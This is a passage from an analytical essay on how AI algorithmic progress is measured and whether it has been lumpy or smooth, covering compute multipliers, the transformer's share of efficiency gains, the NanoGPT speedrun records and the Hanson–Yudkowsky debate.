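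The experimenters couldn't compare the models by loss because each had learned to predict a different kind of text. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and newer recipes a gain of 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of their product.

The experimenters concluded that the gains from recipes and data were mostly independent, because a model that added a fixed effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures don't fit this well. If the gains were independent, the multipliers would combine to about 44×, but they measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The interaction is therefore large when measured in compute, as it was for the parts of the transformer, and how much of the gain is credited to data or to recipes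 depends on how you divide the overlap.

There are several reasons to expect a different split in large models:

- Many changes to the recipe make it possible to train larger models, use longer passages or avoid failed runs, and these benefits don't appear in small experiments.
- Filtering may help large models less than small ones.
- The experimenters tuned the learning rate but few other settings, so they think the results for recipes are less certain than the error bars suggest.
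- They did not test text written by other models or by paid experts, which could make data matter more.

The choice of tests affected the result too. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that such material helps little on tests written in ordinary English. At the largest budget, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a later open model, scored below GPT-2's on the tests, even though it had a lower loss on the same text. The experimenters thought this might be noise, but it shows how easily loss and test scores can rank two recipes differently.

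### The cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes offers another breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests dividing the fall in cost like this:

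| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of particular chips and software | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes's factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses chosen to fit that total, except for the hardware figure, which he bases on the trend in chip prices. Excluding hardware and chip-specific work, data accounts for 56% of the rest on a log scale, compared with about two thirds in the experiment. This only weakly supports the experiment's result, because Byrnes did not measure the factors separately.

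A reply to him, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that published results imply larger gains. It cites a multiplier of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, achieved without distillation or machine-written data. Better data could still be the cause, since better-filtered web text could also raise the score.

Distillation makes compute savings harder to measure. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an older Google model, and took 3% as much compute to train. The multiplier is over 30 if you count only the small model's training. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so anyone starting from nothing would have to train both, using 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. A developer who already has the large model can fairly claim the saving, but we learn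 little from it about how much compute someone would have needed to build the first model with that ability.

### Checks on a capability result

An innovation's multiplier should come from several tests, including some its developers weren't aiming at. Ho and Berg's estimate for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times as high on competition mathematics as on science questions. Reporting the whole range is more informative than reporting an average, which depends on how many of the tests cover mathematics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends adding a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the wording of the prompts before claiming that an ability appeared suddenly.

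The rules for marking answers need the same attention. Chen and colleagues marked a response correct if any of its boxed results was right, and this raised the base model's scores on every test. Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can therefore come from the model learning to put the answer in the expected place.

Both systems should also get the same amount of compute to answer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's solutions averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so the base model could have made two attempts with about the same compute. A fair comparison would let it make the extra attempts and, for example, take the most common of several answers. Counting it as right if any attempt is correct would be too generous unless the user can tell which one is correct.

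The last check is for test questions in the training data. Suppose a model would normally score 50% but has memorised a tenth of the answers. Its score rises to 55%, which looks like a compute multiplier of 1.5 on the curve in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of older competition problems before their reinforcement learning, but they couldn't remove them from the base model's pretraining data. Problems published after the training data was collected are safer, as are invented ones like the algebra that Wang and colleagues used. But a model may still have trained on large amounts of similar material, which can raise its scores on one type of question without making it much better at anything else. Testing it on different kinds of tasks is the best way to detect this.

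## Adding up the record: when the same history looks lumpy or smooth

To judge whether AI progress as a whole has been lumpy or smooth, people have to combine measurements of single innovations into one history. They choose an old method to start from, a list of innovations to include, a way to fit the data and a threshold for calling something a jump. Two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether progress was lumpy or smooth because they made these choices differently.

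### The reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. The models' compute multiplier rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

With no new inventions in this series, the multiplier over the LSTM rises only because the transformer's advantage grows with scale and budgets keep growing. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and make no other changes to their algorithms until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets, their algorithms appear to improve smoothly by about 39% a year for seven years, even though the only change was the 2018 switch.

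A transformer trained on Kaplan's recipe gives yet another rate, which you can calculate from the formula for Chinchilla's advantage.

| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Transformer on Kaplan's recipe | about 54% at 2023 budgets |
| Dense transformer on Chinchilla's recipe | 0% |

The 63% figure is approximate. With the rounded curves for the two architectures, growth is 48% a year if the LSTM's budget grows 4.1-fold and 73% if the transformer's does. The zero figure is also doubtful, because it assumes mixture of experts gives a 2× gain at every scale. The formula from Tian and colleagues implies growth of about 14% a year instead.

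An old reference algorithm is suitable for measuring how far the field has come. A current one is more suitable for checking whether developers are still finding better methods, because the multiplier over an old one can keep rising after they stop.

### Scale and coverage

You can use log shares to divide a total between innovations. An innovation's log share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total.

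At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 352× of a total 3,360× gain to the switch from the LSTM to a transformer using Kaplan's recipe. On a log scale, that is 72% of the gain (ln 352 / ln 3,360). The correction to Kaplan's recipe contributes 3.7×, or 16%, and everything else they include contributes 2.6×, or 12%.

Their total at very small scale is 75.8×, the product of 7.9× for the change from the LSTM to a modern transformer and rough estimates of 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers. Dividing the 7.9× by 1.33×, the gain from later changes to the transformer, leaves about 5.9× for the switch from the LSTM to the original transformer. On a log scale, that switch accounts for ln 5.9 / ln 75.8, or 41%, of the total. This share is calculated from their figures and is not one of their results.

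The 72% and the 41% aren't directly comparable, because the larger total leaves out data and tokenizers and the smaller one leaves out the correction to Kaplan's recipe. The table uses the same figures to separate the effect of scale from the effect of coverage.

| Innovations in the total | Transformer's log share, small scale | Transformer's log share, 2023 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, later components, mixture of experts | 65% | 86% |
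| The same, plus data and tokenizers | 41% | 70% |
| The same as the first row, plus the Kaplan correction | not estimated | 72% |
| All of these | not estimated | 61% |

Adding data and tokenizers lowers the transformer's share by 24 percentage points at small scale, slightly more than the difference between the two scales in the first row. The calculation assumes better data is worth 3× at any scale. If it were worth 12×, as in the experiment on yearly data recipes, the share in the bottom right corner would fall from 61% to 53%.

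Log shares are much less sensitive than multipliers to errors in the extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues altered the exponents, their highest estimate of the total gain was more than 70 times their lowest. If the other innovations keep the same multipliers, the transformer's share of the log gain only rises from 64% to 78% over that range. The claim that the switch to the transformer accounts for most of the gain from the innovations they counted is therefore safer than any estimate of that gain's size.

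### A steady trend by assumption

A different approach is to fit one statistical model to many published results. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a scaling law in parameters and data, but replaced the actual number of parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

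Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are constant rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×.

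Because a and b are constant, the main model can only produce a smooth history. Suppose the field made a single 100× improvement halfway through a ten-year record and no other progress. If the published models are spread evenly over the decade, the best-fitting straight line on a log scale rises by a factor of 2 every year. The line shows steady progress that never happened, and it overstates the total improvement, since doubling every year for ten years gives about 1,000× instead of 100×.

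Ho and colleagues looked for a break by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. The difference was very pronounced when they chose the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but small for the other years they tried. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they warned that they had too little data to detect smaller ones.

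They also tried about 90 versions of the model. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they preferred. The data therefore aren't enough to distinguish steady improvement from a switch to methods that scale better.

Their estimate of 7.2× for the transformer comes from a model that gives it a fixed advantage. On a log scale, 7.2× is about 20% of the 22,000×, or nearly two years of progress. The confidence interval, 3.3× to 45.7×, corresponds to shares of 12% to 38%. Gundlach and colleagues get 72% largely because they let the transformer's advantage grow with compute. In the model with a fixed advantage, the time trend can absorb that growth, since later models also used more compute.

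### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this kind of model treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at a given time. Laboratories usually use small experiments to learn how good their methods are, then decide how much compute and data to use. The quality of their algorithms is therefore likely to be related to the amount of compute and data they use, which distorts the estimates.

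The direction of the error depends on whether laboratories with better methods use more data or less. If they use more, the model attributes some of the gains from their methods to data, so it underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less, because they can beat their rivals without as much data, the model overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where algorithms really improved by 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

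Whitfill has one piece of evidence on the size of the error. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by β, the exponent that describes how much loss falls as data increases. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill grants that it could have many other causes.

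Taken literally, the ninefold correction is too large. The ninth root of 22,000 is about 3, so all the innovations of that period together would have been worth only 3×. But Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9× for just some of them, on tiny models, where the transformer's advantage is smallest. Selection bias probably explains only part of the gap between the two exponents.

The objection still matters for the argument about lumpiness, because a model that assumes every laboratory has the same algorithms on a given date rules out the kind of lead that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about. If one laboratory had a method five times better than anyone else's, its result would appear in the model as noise.

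In his later post for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's note a potentially devastating rebuttal. He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, partly because different methods agree. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on a broad set of exam questions with about the same training compute, which suggests an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. His best guess for all kinds of training is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

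### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public history of small improvements comes from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists every record time, its date and the changes behind it. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The starting code trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes.

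The gain in the table is the previous record time divided by the new one.

| Record | Date | Main changes | Minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | Starting code | 45.0 | |
| 2 | 6 June | Tuned learning rate, rotary positions | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 4 October | Muon optimiser | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 11 October | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 14 October | New activation function and three other changes | 15.2 | 1.47 |
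| 6 | 18 October | Muon's extra work divided between chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 18 October | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 3 November | Separate token tables for input and output | 10.8 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 6 November | Extra shortcut connections and two other changes | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 8 November | Lower-precision numbers | 7.8 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 10 November | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08 |
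| 12 | 19 November | FlexAttention, a faster attention library | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 13 | 24 November | Attention span that widens during training | 4.66 | 1.08 |
| 14 | 4 December | Extra token tables used inside attention | 4.41 | 1.06 |
| 15 | 8 December | Rearranged tables, faster code | 3.95 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 10 December | Split tables, limited attention span | 3.80 | 1.04 |
| 17 | 17 December | Fewer tables, one attention layer removed | 3.57 | 1.06 |
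| 18 | 4 January 2025 | Tighter cap on output scores | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| 19 | 13 January | 8-bit output layer and two other changes | 3.14 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 16 January | Five changes, mostly to attention and optimisers | 2.99 | 1.05 |
| 21 | 26 January | Less text per update | 2.93 | 1.02 |

The total gain is 15.3×. The typical record improved on the last by about 9%, and none improved on it by as much as 1.5×. But the three largest gains account for 40% of the total on a log scale, and the five largest for 59%. You could fairly describe this history as many small steps, or as a few larger steps and many small ones.

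The answer also depends on what you count as one step. Records 3, 4 and 6 concern the Muon optimiser, and together they gained 1.63×, more than any single record. Record 5 combines four separate changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks a later stretch of the contest into 16 changes, which saved roughly 0.5 to 4 seconds each. The four largest account for half of the estimated saving.

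### Progress by record and by date

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, followed the contest up to March 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The table divides the contest into four periods.

| Period | Minutes at start and end | New records | Average gain per record | Time to halve the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
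| May to 4 October 2024 | 45 to 24.9 | 2 | 34% | 151 days |
| 4 October to 19 November 2024 | 24.9 to 5.03 | 9 | 19% | 20 days |
| 19 November 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 | 9 | 6% | 87 days |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 56 | 1.3% | about 13 months |

Progress slows from the start when measured by record number, but when measured by date it suddenly speeds up in October 2024 and slows again six weeks later. Much of this burst may be due to more people working on the problem. The list shows one contributor for record 2 (Jordan), two for record 3 (Jordan and a colleague), and six for record 20.

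You can test for a break by splitting the gains into two groups and comparing their averages. Among the first 21 records, the best split comes after record 12. The average gain is 22% up to that point and 6% afterwards. The F statistic, which compares the variation that the split explains with the variation that remains, is 10.4. A value above 4.4 is normally significant at the 5% level, but the threshold is nearer 9 when you choose the split after looking at the data. So there is some evidence of a break, though there are only 20 gains, and they vary much more before the split than after it.

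Neither axis measures effort, because contestants decide when to submit a record and how many changes to put in it, and the list leaves out all the ideas that failed. Rule changes also affect the recorded times. After record 21, Jordan changed how the contest timed runs, and the same code went from 2.93 minutes to 3.00, a slowdown of about 2%. That is larger than the average improvement from a later record.

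By June 2026, Wang (2026) had reported a record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7. This 3% improvement is larger than the average step since early 2025, but it does not change the overall pattern.

### Depth in the speedrun

METR used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help classify the records by how non-obvious the ideas were. Records based on shallow or moderate ideas account for about 21× of the total 31× gain, or 89% on a log scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining 11%, or about 1.5×.

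METR counts Muon as a breakthrough because developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. It gives the switch to FlexAttention as an example of a shallow contribution with a big effect. FlexAttention is a sophisticated library, but the contestant only had to adopt it. In this contest, that switch gained more (1.43×) than the first version of Muon did (1.26×).

METR also classifies the speedrun records by where the ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries gained 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. The contestants mostly made small improvements because other people had already made many of the larger ones. Anyone who uses the speedrun as evidence that AI progress consists of tweaks has to decide whether to count only the work of applying an idea or also the work of coming up with it.

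The contest is also unrepresentative in ways that favour small steps. It keeps the training text, the chips and the target fixed. It measures time, so a software upgrade counts even if it saves no FLOP. Some of its tricks may work only on small models. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for the older code. That 2.5× gain was smaller than the 3.4× to 3.8× gain the small model had already made by then.

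### How many years make a jump

People also need a definition of a jump. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the history and future of technology, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It focuses on jumps of more than ten years.

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet got 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data, and AI Impacts uses the 16.4% figure.

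The error had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 points equaled 3.9 years of progress at that rate, about three more than the one year that had passed. But a drop from 50% to 49% is much easier than a drop from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also tried two other scales. The jump is about four years on the logarithm of the error, and about six on 1 divided by the error. It is less than ten years on all three scales.

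This result is fragile because it depends on only two earlier contests. If the best 2011 entry had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the earlier trend would have been half as steep on the log scale, and AlexNet's gain would have equaled more than ten years of progress at that rate.

The same calculation for the transformer depends even more on the previous rate.

| Transformer's multiplier | Years of progress if needs halve every 8.4 months | Years of progress at 30% a year |
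|---|---|---|
| 7.2× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 77× (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 4.4 | 17 |

The 8.4-month rate comes from a trend that includes the transformer's contribution, which makes the transformer look less unusual. The 30% figure is Byrnes's rough estimate for improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's recipe. AI Impacts' definition requires a measurement of progress in the years just before 2017, which neither figure provides.

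Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a lower threshold in a discussion with Byrnes about sudden advances. He counted a jump as huge if it equaled at least two years of overall AI progress, which he estimated as perhaps a 400× increase in effective compute. He thought there was about a 10% chance of such a jump before AI systems could fully automate AI research. AlexNet passes a two-year threshold on all three of AI Impacts' scales, although Greenblatt meant progress in AI as a whole, not in a single contest.

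The transformer comes close to Greenblatt's threshold but probably doesn't reach it. Its multiplier is in the hundreds or thousands at 2023 budgets, but that advantage built up as budgets grew over six years, so only the 77× at 2017 budgets could count as arriving at once. If training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms were improving 2.7-fold a year, overall progress was about 11-fold a year, and 77× equals 1.8 years of progress.

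### Citations as a test of lumpiness

Hanson's test uses citations instead of compute multipliers. Bigger advances get more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. In most disciplines, the distributions look nearly the same when researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected that machine learning's citations would not be much more unequal.

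Hanson also considered a serious objection, that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best ideas in one field are worth 1.5×, 1.4× and 1.3×, and those in another are worth 100×, 1.4× and 1.3×. If researchers in both fields give the best idea 1,000 citations, the second 500 and the third 300, citations are equally concentrated in both, even though the second field is far lumpier. Hanson replied that this would be surprising, and that he would want clear evidence that fields differ so much in lumpiness.

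However, the research he quotes gives some reason to take the objection seriously. It partly attributes the common pattern to heavily cited papers attracting more citations, which could make citations very unequal in any field, whatever the sizes of its advances. If so, finding the same inequality in machine learning would be weak evidence that its progress is as smooth as other fields', while finding much more inequality would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

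Hanson suggested that patent values might be more directly relevant, since they are closer to what an invention is worth. For language models, compute multipliers are more direct still. Their log shares can show concentration without relying on citation choices, but researchers have so far measured multipliers for only a few innovations.

### How each side reads the record

Gundlach and colleagues think progress has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture, and they expect that future progress may also depend on new architectures. Their evidence about the past is reasonably good for the set of innovations they studied. It is weaker evidence of a general pattern, because it rests on one change of architecture and one correction to a recipe, and their study stops in 2023. They also leave about 6.5× of the 22,000× estimated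 by Ho and colleagues unexplained, and acknowledge that many small innovations could account for some of it.

Byrnes also sees a few important ideas followed by modest refinement. He calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method, which counts the transformer's growing advantage as new algorithmic progress. His total of less than 10× since 2018 allows 2× or 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five other well-known changes, and another 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He excludes techniques for handling long passages, which he considers very important but can't quantify.

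He is also sceptical of Amodei's guess that algorithms improve about 4× a year, which would come to 16,000× over seven years. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, they may record a 1.5× improvement. But the company is no more efficient than it was before the purchase, and anyone who multiplies that 1.5× by the growth in compute will overstate its progress. A long list of real engineering achievements can therefore add up to very little. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

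People who share Hanson's view can point to the speedrun, where most of the gain came from shallow and moderate changes, and to the transformer's many precursors. They can also accept the large multipliers Gundlach and colleagues report, because Google published the transformer and its rivals could use it too. Most of the transformer's advantage at 2023 budgets appeared only as the whole field trained larger models. That history would have been different if Google had kept the design secret. Hanson's argument is weakest for a secret innovation whose value grows with scale.
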